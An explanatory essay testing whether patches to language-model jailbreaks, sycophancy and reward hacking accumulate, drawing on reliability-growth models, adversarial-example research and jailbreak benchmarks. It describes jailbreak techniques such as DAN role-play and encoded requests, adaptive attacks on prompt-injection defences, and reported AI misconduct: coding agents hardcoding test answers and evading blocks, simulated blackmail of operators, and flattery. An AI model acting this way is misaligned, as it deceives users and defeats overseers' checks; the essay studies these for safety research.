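# Patching jailbreaks and specification gaming in language models as a test of incrementalism

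## What is being patched, and the claim that patching adds up

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and so do coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Since late 2022, developers have repeatedly had to repair three kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, someone talks a model into giving help its developers built it to refuse. In sycophancy, the model flatters its users. In reward hacking, it scores well on a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure.

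A patch here is any change a developer makes to stop a known failure, from retraining the model to rolling back an update. Several years of patches bear on an older dispute about how to make much more capable AI systems safe. Incrementalism is the view that developers can do this by finding and fixing failures one after another, without a single conceptual breakthrough. Its opponents think this kind of repair misses the main problem.

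### Three failures

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer built it to refuse. Suppose a homework site for children runs a chatbot trained never to write insults. The chatbot declines when a pupil asks for an insult, but when the pupil then asks for a scene in which two pirates quarrel, it writes insults as dialogue. Some of the first jailbreaks of ChatGPT were almost as simple. According to Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, users told the chatbot that it was in "developer mode". The cases that worry developers work the same way, but the request is for help with weapons rather than insults.

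Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their own interests. For example, a user writes that lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption and asks whether that is right, and the chatbot agrees and compliments the user's grasp of geology. Often the flattery is just praise. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, users reported that it had praised a business plan for selling excrement on a stick. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes this among several examples.

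As an example of reward hacking, suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a function that gives the day of the week for any date. The project contains four automatic tests, each a date with its correct answer. The agent writes a function that recognises those four dates and returns their answers. The function passes every test but doesn't work for any other date.

Reward hacking of this sort is a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Specification gaming counts as reward hacking when the target is the score on which developers train or test the model. Specification gaming is older than chatbots. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a program that was supposed to race a boat in a video game but instead drove in circles collecting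 bonus items, because the items earned points.

### How a chat model is made, and where the failures enter

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and picks up grammar, facts, programming and a lot of material that a chatbot shouldn't pass on. It then learns by imitation, training on conversations that people have written to show how the developer wants it to respond. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training pushes it towards whatever scores well.

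The score can come from several sources, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how each goes wrong. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chat model is trained to raise that prediction, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. With AI feedback, another model does the judging, and its blind spots carry over into the score. Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the known answer, cover only the result and not how the model got there, although they look objective.

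Each of these scores is a proxy for what the developer cares about, the real worth of an answer. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as R − S, where R is the answer's real worth and S is its score. Early in training, R and S tend to rise together. Under stronger optimization pressure, the model moves towards kinds of answer that were rare in the data behind the score, and for those answers S can keep rising while R falls. On this account, a flattering reply and a rewritten test are both examples of the proxy gap.

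So sycophancy enters training mostly through human scores. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions, including the one about lava. In a non-negligible share of cases, reward models trained on human preferences ranked a well-written answer that affirmed the misconception above a correct one. Any chat model trained against such a reward model is sometimes rewarded for agreeing with a mistake.

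Reward hacking arises mostly when training uses automatic checks, though it can occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero points to a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained models on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models learned to pick out scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Jailbreaks have a different cause. The model gains knowledge in pre-training, and later training teaches it, by example and correction, to withhold some of that knowledge. It then refuses requests that resemble the examples, and a jailbreak works because it doesn't resemble them closely enough to be refused.

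### Human attackers and faulty scores

Developers who patch jailbreaks face human opponents. When a model refuses a request, someone rewords it and tries again, and when the developer patches that wording, the same person looks for a way around the patch. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, describes a cottage industry of such people, the best of whom often succeed within hours of a model's release.

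Training itself produces failures such as chatbots flattering people and coding agents faking tests, with no attacker involved. The score used in training rewards these behaviors, and each success strengthens the habit. In principle, this helps the developer, who controls the score and can correct it without an attacker then looking for a way around the fix.

In practice the contrast is less clear. Companies want to please their users, who enjoy agreeable chatbots, so the commercial pressure towards sycophancy remains after any one fix. A capable coding agent can also look for ways round an obstacle without anyone prompting it to. Rogero reports that when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get past the block. This kind of resistance grows as models become more capable, whereas resistance to a jailbreak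 patch depends on how many people are trying to get past it and how hard they try.

A lull in published jailbreaks is therefore limited evidence of progress, since skilled attackers may have been busy elsewhere. A year of heavy use without much flattery or test-cheating is better evidence, provided somebody was measuring those behaviors.

### Where a patch can go

The most direct place to patch a model is its training data. A developer adds examples of the right behaviour, or removes material that taught the wrong one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. Earlier models had sometimes acted against their operators in simulated workplaces, for instance by blackmailing them. Anthropic created some example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model, and the behaviour fell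 to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic measured this itself, in the kinds of situations it already knew about.

New training data helps little in situations unlike any of its examples, and the returns diminish. In an early post on chatbot training on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had to find and punish about 6,000 bad responses to halve the rate of bad responses. He guesses that another 6,000 might halve it again. If each further 6,000 did halve the rate, going from one failure in a hundred to under one in a million would take fourteen halvings, or 84,000 examples, and the rate would still not be zero.

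Changing the reward gets closer to the source of sycophancy and reward hacking. But the new reward is also an imperfect proxy, and a small bias in it can spread to later models. Rogero retells an example from OpenAI's account of April 2026. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention goblins, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several versions ended up with the fixation. By then, correcting the reward alone would have left the goblin mentions in the training data.

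A filter doesn't change the model itself, so it has no effect on how the model responds to a request that gets past it. The usual kind is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer can add one to a finished model and update it when a new jailbreak turns up, but it produces some false positives, harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Filters also suit jailbreaks far better than the other two failures, because a classifier can recognise instructions for a weapon from the text alone. Whether praise is flattery depends on the work praised, and a faked solution looks like a real one until somebody tries it on another date.

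Developers therefore tend to stack filters on top of training. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes layering defenses so that an accident would require all of them to fail. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets through. That assumption is weak because an attacker who knows about both layers will look for something that both miss.

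Developers can counter reward hacking by repairing the test environment, meaning the tasks, files and tests used to train or evaluate a coding model. For example, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) took 103 coding problems, made their tests incorrect and left loopholes open, such as returning the expected outputs directly. It then closed every loophole in a second version and used that version to train models that did not cheat, as a comparison. This is feasible when researchers know all the loopholes in advance. Rogero is more pessimistic about working environments, where better tests reduce cheating but preventing every form of it is usually not feasible. Repairing an environment also only removes an opportunity to cheat, which may not change how the model behaves in the next environment that has loopholes.

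Withdrawing an update is the fastest and crudest patch. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after releasing it. A developer can do this without understanding what went wrong, but it only restores the previous version, with whatever faults that version had. Withdrawal is no use once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

Telling the model to stop is simpler than any of these measures, but it works poorly. Rogero reproduces figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for a task on which a model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the model cheated 95% of the time. Elon Musk had a similar experience with Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, after it began making antisemitic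 remarks in 2025. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* says that he adjusted Grok's standing instructions without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

### The claim, the denial and the test

Incrementalists expect repairs to accumulate. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares AI to aviation, where no grand theory explains why aircraft crash and engineers "patch little problems" as they find them. OpenAI likewise claims that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

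The opposing claim is that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, has a central problem that fixing symptoms does not solve. In a July 2022 post, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this problem arises when a system's abilities begin to carry over to new domains much further than its good behaviour does, and that most research plans do not address it. Scott Alexander, replying to Decker on Astral Codex Ten, adds that punishing an AI for misbehaviour may change its motives or may only teach it not to get caught.

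Both camps can accept that a particular patch worked, but they disagree about what happens next. Researchers can check this, up to a point, in deployed language models, and one reason is that so many people use them. According to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release on 30 November 2022 and over a hundred million by January. In 2025, OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users. If each of them held one conversation a week, a failure that occurred in one conversation in a million would still occur 500 times a week, often enough for somebody to notice.

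Releases are also frequent. Anthropic released new Claude models in May, September and November of 2025, and each gave outsiders a chance to see whether the last repairs still worked. Sometimes the whole cycle takes place before a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, then added tests, training and monitoring before restoring limited access. Almost four years of such repairs are now available to examine, enough to ask whether they look more like repairs in aviation or in computer security, where attackers adapt to each fix.

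*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that more capable models have so far also been better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This evidence covers only systems whose work people can still follow. Leike is optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, but he calls this doing alignment "on easy mode" and expects that many current methods won't work the same way once people no longer understand what the models are doing.

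## How to tell a converging safety record from an arms race

A safety record converges if new failures become steadily rarer for the same amount of use and searching. In an arms race, someone answers each repair with a new way round it, so safety lasts only as long as the defender keeps spending. Both kinds of record contain many successful repairs, so counting repairs won't tell them apart. Aviation, which Decker chose as his model for AI, is an example of convergence over half a century.

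### Fifty years of safer flights

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) measured airline safety by the risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide figures.

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
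| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade. By the last period it was 39 times lower than in the first. Fortune (2025) notes that the pace didn't slow even though each year's record was harder to beat. The figures stop at 2022, so they exclude later accidents such as the collision at Reagan airport in Washington.

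Barnett and Reig Torra measured the trend rather than its causes, but Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of American regulators and accident investigators. Repairs can accumulate in aviation partly because most crashes have physical causes, which don't adapt to repairs. Metal fatigue cracks a wing the same way whether or not engineers have studied it, so a stronger part stays stronger. Most countries also require an official investigation after a fatal airline crash, whether or not the airline wants one. If investigators find a design fault, regulators can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type.

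Institutions seem to matter as much as engineering here. In 2018–2022, boarding a flight in the countries with the worst records was 36.5 times as risky as in the countries with the best. Barnett points out that the lagging countries could in theory catch up faster by applying lessons others have already learned.

Unlike metal fatigue, hijackers and bombers adapt to repairs. Barnett and Reig Torra counted deliberate attacks along with accidents and still found that the risk kept falling. So an industry's safety record can converge even when the industry has some adversaries, at least if most of its failures are accidents. The developer of a hosted chatbot also has one of aviation's advantages, since a patch on the company's servers reaches every user at once.

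### The reliability-growth formula

Engineers have a standard formula for a record like this. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed a regularity in test data from generators, hydro-mechanical devices and jet engines. When he plotted the average failure rate so far against total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, expresses the same regularity as a power law:

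N(t) = λt^β

For patching, N(t) is best read as the number of distinct failures people have found by time t. The parameter λ is the number they find in the first unit of time, and β sets how the pace changes after that. The rate of new failures at time t is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1). When β is below 1, the rate falls and the system is getting more reliable. When β equals 1, the rate stays constant despite the engineers' repairs. When β is above 1, the rate rises and the system is getting less reliable.

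Suppose λ is 10 and time is in years. With β = 0.5, people find new failures at a rate of 5 a year at year 1 and 2.5 a year at year 4, when the total reaches 20. With β = 1, the rate stays at 10 a year and the total at year 4 is 40. With β = 1.5, the rate rises from 15 to 30 a year between years 1 and 4, and the total reaches 80. All three records have ten failures at the end of the first year, so you can't tell them apart by the first year's total.

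Real data are also noisy. The handbook gives the example of an aircraft that engineers inspected every 20 flight hours, finding 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures. The failure rate fell from an average of 0.65 per flight hour in the first 20 hours to 0.38 at the end of the 100 hours, but anyone who stopped after the second inspection would have thought the aircraft was getting worse. The best estimate of β over all 100 hours is about 0.75, which means the aircraft improved a little more slowly than usual. *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives typical values for industrial testing that correspond to a β between 0.4 and 0.7.

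There is also a limit on how fast repairs can reduce failures. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) derived it for large programs in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. The chance that any one bug survives t random tests falls exponentially, but a large program has bugs of very different frequencies. Testers soon remove the common ones and are left with many rare ones, so the failure rate of the whole program falls no faster than k/t, where k is a constant. At best, halving the failure rate takes twice as much testing in total. (With β = 0.5 it takes four times as much.) A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. By the same reasoning, developers who want a chatbot to fail less than once in a million conversations need to test it on at least a million and fix what they find.

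### Why a search for faults breaks the formula

The formula works when t measures ordinary use. The Department of Defense warns that the formula will be inaccurate if the testing doesn't reflect how people will use the system, and people hunting for jailbreaks deliberately use a chatbot in ways that ordinary users don't. The count of published jailbreaks might jump because a company offered a reward, even if the model hasn't changed.

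Rarity also gives much less protection against people who search for failures deliberately. A mechanical fault that occurs on one flight in ten million endangers only that flight. But a jailbreak that ordinary users would stumble on once in ten million conversations works in every conversation for the person who has found it, until the developer patches it.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, put numbers on the defender's problem in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he manages only 1,000 hours of testing a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours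 of testing a year. By Anderson's count Brian finds 100,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 10%. After ten years Brian will have found it, but by then Paddy will have found nine more.

Anderson's arithmetic is off by a factor of ten. At the rates he gives, ten million hours of testing would turn up about 10,000 bugs, and Brian's chance of having found Paddy's would be about 1%. The correction makes his point stronger. But his point depends on there being so many bugs that different testers find different ones. If Windows had only a few dozen serious bugs, all fairly easy to find, Brian would soon have them all. So whether the argument applies to jailbreaks depends largely on whether they are more like a million separate bugs or a few dozen families.

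Counts of known faults can also mislead because attackers may keep quiet about the faults they find. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency learning that staff have found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Jailbreakers who want something from a model have a similar reason not to publish.

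Some security engineers think this way of counting is too gloomy. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it's worth, even if the system is still vulnerable. For example, a defender can isolate the parts of a system from each other so that an attacker needs several bugs at once. If Paddy needed three, he would take about three years to find them, and Brian might fix one in the meantime. This is a good answer to thieves, who give up when theft stops paying, but it's less reassuring about someone who wants help with a weapon and needs to succeed only once.

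### Thirty broken defences

Before chatbots, machine learning had an arms race over image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program misidentifies it. To make one, the attacker calculates how small changes to the pixels would affect the program's answer, then changes the image step by step to make a mistake more likely. Since about 2013, researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have tried to break them.

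Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for spotting altered images and defeated all ten. Five added no protection against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. For example, two of the ten methods trained a network to recognise altered pictures of handwritten digits, and caught at least 98% of them when the attack was not designed to fool the detector. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector too, it succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more.

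A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the information that an attacker uses to decide which way to change the pixels. The models still made mistakes, and an attacker could find them by approximating the missing information. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

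By 2020, researchers were testing the defences they proposed much more carefully. In 2017 almost none had used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2018 a third had, and by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, which they had chosen for variety before knowing how they would do. They used only well-known tools, but had to tailor each attack. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

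The three studies tested 32 defences and broke 30, one of them only partly. Better testing by the inventors hardly changed the result, which seems the most telling finding. The main defence that survived was adversarial training, which trains the program on altered images until it classifies them correctly. Its inventors' claims held up in the tests by Athalye and colleagues, where it got 47% of attacked images right, compared with 95% for an ordinary network that nobody was attacking.

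Little has changed since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle of defences being proposed and broken. Some newer defences come with a mathematical proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer, but an alteration can typically exceed that size and still be invisible to people.

The comparison with language models is imperfect. Most of these attackers could inspect the network they were attacking, which someone typing into a hosted chatbot can't do. But they could alter an image only slightly, whereas a jailbreaker can write anything. Researchers now run adaptive attacks against language model defences too.

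### Six questions for each case

A developer can check whether old faults return by keeping every known failure as a test and rerunning the tests on each new version. Fixes often fail, even in ordinary software, and Brady and colleagues mention a proposal to assume that only 85% of them work. A fault that keeps coming back is strong evidence against convergence. If no fault returns, that is weaker evidence for convergence, because the developer may have trained the model on the test examples.

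A more informative question is whether each new fault takes more hours of skilled searching to find. Brady and colleagues observe that a debugging team makes quick progress and then reaches diminishing returns, but that a new tester who takes over the program often finds important bugs quite quickly. A red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) may therefore stop finding jailbreaks because it has used up its own ideas. A rise in the hours needed per jailbreak is stronger evidence of convergence if newcomers face it too.

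*Does a fix cover variants nobody foresaw?* Anderson offers Brian such a fix as one way out. If half of the dangerous bugs are of one type, such as overflows of a particular area of memory, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) might remove them all at once, including those neither man has found. Adversarial training does less, because training a program on one kind of image alteration gives it only limited protection against other kinds. For a language model, the test is to try the patch on attacks that its designers didn't have when they made it.

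Another test is whether anyone gains by undoing the fix. Jailbreakers do, and sometimes the defender does too, as when a company profits from a chatbot that flatters its customers. It also matters whether the people who can maintain a fix are the ones who suffer when it lapses. Anderson gives an example from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and had epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

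Any developer can stop jailbreaks by making a chatbot that refuses everything, so each fix must also be judged by how much less useful it makes the model. Barnett's measure of aviation safety avoids this problem because it counts deaths per boarding, and an airline can't improve its score by grounding its planes. The image defences had no such safeguard. When Carlini and Wagner tried the two digit detectors on colour photographs, for which their inventors had made no claims, catching 70% of the altered images meant also flagging 40% of the unaltered ones. A safety classifier with that rate of false positives would be useless in a chatbot.

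The last question is whether the next model keeps the gain. In *NHPP power law*, another page of its engineering handbook, NIST assumes that a system stays at the reliability it has reached when engineers stop improving it. That is reasonable for a machine that stays the same, but AI companies replace their models several times a year. Brady and colleagues found that when programmers build software partly from well-tested components, the new code accounts for most of the remaining failures. A newly trained model may be mostly new in this sense. In the example with λ = 10 and β = 0.5, a developer who replaced the model every year and lost all the gains would find ten new failures every year. Each model would improve throughout its life, but the long-run record would look the same as with β = 1.

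## Refusal training against published jailbreaks, 2022 to 2026

Chatbot jailbreaks provide the longest record of patching. Users began posting them online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of the early ones relied on role-play. In the best known, users asked ChatGPT to play DAN (short for "do anything now"), a character who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI updated the model to resist such prompts, users posted new versions, and OpenAI updated it again.

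### A year of shared prompts

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the people sharing jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts posted only one. But 28 accounts kept revising jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 over 250 days.

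Many of the jailbreaks were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them by similar wording into 131 groups. Nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The eleven larger groups lasted between 68 and 280 days. The original DAN prompt appeared in their data on 8 January 2023, its variants had reached other forums a month later, and the group stopped spreading in October. Jailbreaks also got longer, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models.

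These figures measure how long people kept sharing a prompt, not how long it worked. They also exclude prompts that people kept private. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the eleven largest groups by combining them with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited its models from answering. They gave the combined prompts to three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time.

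| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The rate without a jailbreak is high because the questions covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal opinions, where the model usually answered. The March version answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and an average of 52% with one.

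The June update made almost no difference, but the November one stopped most of the published prompts, apparently by recognising the prompts rather than the harm in the questions. The model answered the same questions without a jailbreak as readily as before, and it refused to work out 1 + 1 when the sum came inside one of the disabled jailbreaks. Light automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to as much as 39%, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to 86%, usually within ten tries. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 less popular jailbreaks, from the smaller groups, and found three that still worked more than 80% of the time after the update.

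### Why a fix leaves room for variants

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for this pattern, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can surround a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that an ordinary refusal would break, so the model has to disobey them or answer the request, and it often answers. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing two such jailbreaks with altered versions that kept the form but removed most of the conflict. On GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the first jailbreak worked on 22% of requests and its altered version on 6%, while the second worked on 25% and its altered version on none.

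A developer can patch a jailbreak of this kind by training the model on examples where it refuses despite conflicting instructions. But the model must still follow instructions to be useful, so users can look for another way to set up the same conflict. The developer can also train the model to refuse a whole style of request, though it will then refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, for example. The strongest role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude. However, Claude also refused a harmless request that came with the same role-play.

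Mismatched generalization is the gap between the many kinds of text covered by pre-training and the far fewer covered by safety training. Because of this gap, a model may understand and answer a harmful request written in a code or an unusual format. Adding the code to the refusal examples fixes that case, but the next model may understand codes that this one can't. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in a common computer format, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them. The more capable GPT-4 could, and it complied with 34% of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data wouldn't remove either of the two causes of jailbreaks they had identified, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

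Combining jailbreaks makes the developer's task harder. Wei and colleagues tried their jailbreaks on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and graded the answers by hand. Most simple techniques worked on only a fraction of the requests, but the best combination worked on 94% with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. Every request succeeded on each model with at least one of the 28 attacks they counted.

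Jailbreaks could resemble Anderson's million separate bugs even if there are only a few dozen basic techniques, because techniques can be combined. Thirty techniques give 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Many of these combinations would fail, but a developer would struggle to find and train against all the ones that work. Training the model to recognise a harmful request in any form would remove this problem, and the dispute is largely over whether many small patches can teach it to do this.

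The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested combinations of jailbreak techniques that had failed individually and reported support for mismatched generalization.

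### Old lists and new attackers

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of published jailbreaks. This makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the prompts on the list worked on earlier models and the developer may have trained on some of them. The test also leaves out the different prompts a person would try after one failed.

Researchers had learned from adversarial images how to test defences, but they didn't apply the lesson to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judge in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago.

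The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and smaller organisations, attacked twelve published defences. Only two were mainly for jailbreaks. The other ten dealt with prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email. For most of the twelve, the reported attack success rate had been near zero.

| Defence | Built against | Success of adaptive attacks |
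|---|---|---|
| RPO (added instructions) | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers (retraining) | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching (changes to the prompt) | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (retraining) | Prompt injection | 96% |
| StruQ (retraining) | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (filters) | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
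| PIGuard (filter) | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON (hidden check) | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
| Data Sentinel (hidden check) | Prompt injection | Every case tested |

MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, compared with 96% when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defense. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had also let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks.

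Most of the adaptive attacks came from programs that revised each attempt based on the last one. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked the prompt-injection defences by hand. On a selected set of tasks, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every task. Most individual attempts failed, but an attacker needs only one success. When GPT-5 was the model behind MELON, only about 1% or 2% of submissions worked.

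Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, partly because automatic scores had proved unreliable. One of their attack programs had reward-hacked by repeating a phrase many times, which raised its score without defeating the defence.

The study shows that a low success rate on a fixed list is poor evidence of robustness, but it is less informative about whether jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power and say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their attack on the two jailbreak defences also used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, which users of a hosted chatbot normally can't see. They mostly tested research defences one at a time, whereas a company can combine several and change them after an attack. They did get past combined filters too, though they consider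 filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Refusals in the models of 2026

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, lists 34 attack methods and 20 defence methods. It sorts the attacks into seven types and concludes that defence research lags far behind. Nine of the attacks date from 2023, seventeen from 2024 and eight from 2025. The list is a selection, so a reliability-growth curve fitted to these counts would mean little.

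Xu and colleagues also object that 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys they reviewed measured attacks only by their success rate. They test 13 attacks and 5 defences on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and also measure cost, consistency and loss of usefulness. They use automated judges to decide whether each answer fulfils the original harmful request, and compare four such judges with human graders. The tests don't cover the current generation of models.

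One measure of a defence, the defence success rate, is (α − α_d)/α, where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. It depends on the attacker, so a developer could truthfully report very different rates for the same patch. For GPT-3.5 in 2023, treating the November version as the March version plus a defence gives (0.685 − 0.103)/0.685, or about 85%. With the most effective rewording method, α_d rises to 0.388 and the defence success rate falls to about 43%.

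The best figures for recent models come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco, a researcher at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, published results in June for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybercrime to bad medical advice. An open-weight model without safety training generated the adaptive attacks, with access only to the target's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

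| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and search pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The fixed templates included DAN-style role-play and several kinds of code, which were the main jailbreak methods of 2023. They worked 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, out of almost 47,000 attempts on each model. Adaptive search succeeded far more often, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

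Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It replied to 56% of the persuasion and search attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Not replying prevents harm as well as refusing does, but Franco's benchmark contained no harmless requests, so it can't show how often Fable 5 would also have failed to answer those.

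Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall. It had improved on child safety, where the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But on requests about crime and fraud, the success rate of a single persuasive rewrite rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. If these figures are right, a new model can improve in one area and get worse in another, as one would expect if each release loses some of the progress made in earlier ones.

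Franco acknowledges that the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacking model than the attacks on the other two, so some of the difference may reflect a better attacker. One of Franco's counterarguments is that the two Fable models did equally well under adaptive search once they replied, but the paper's table gives 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. A more persuasive argument is that a stronger attacker should not have made child-safety requests less likely to succeed. The decline is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

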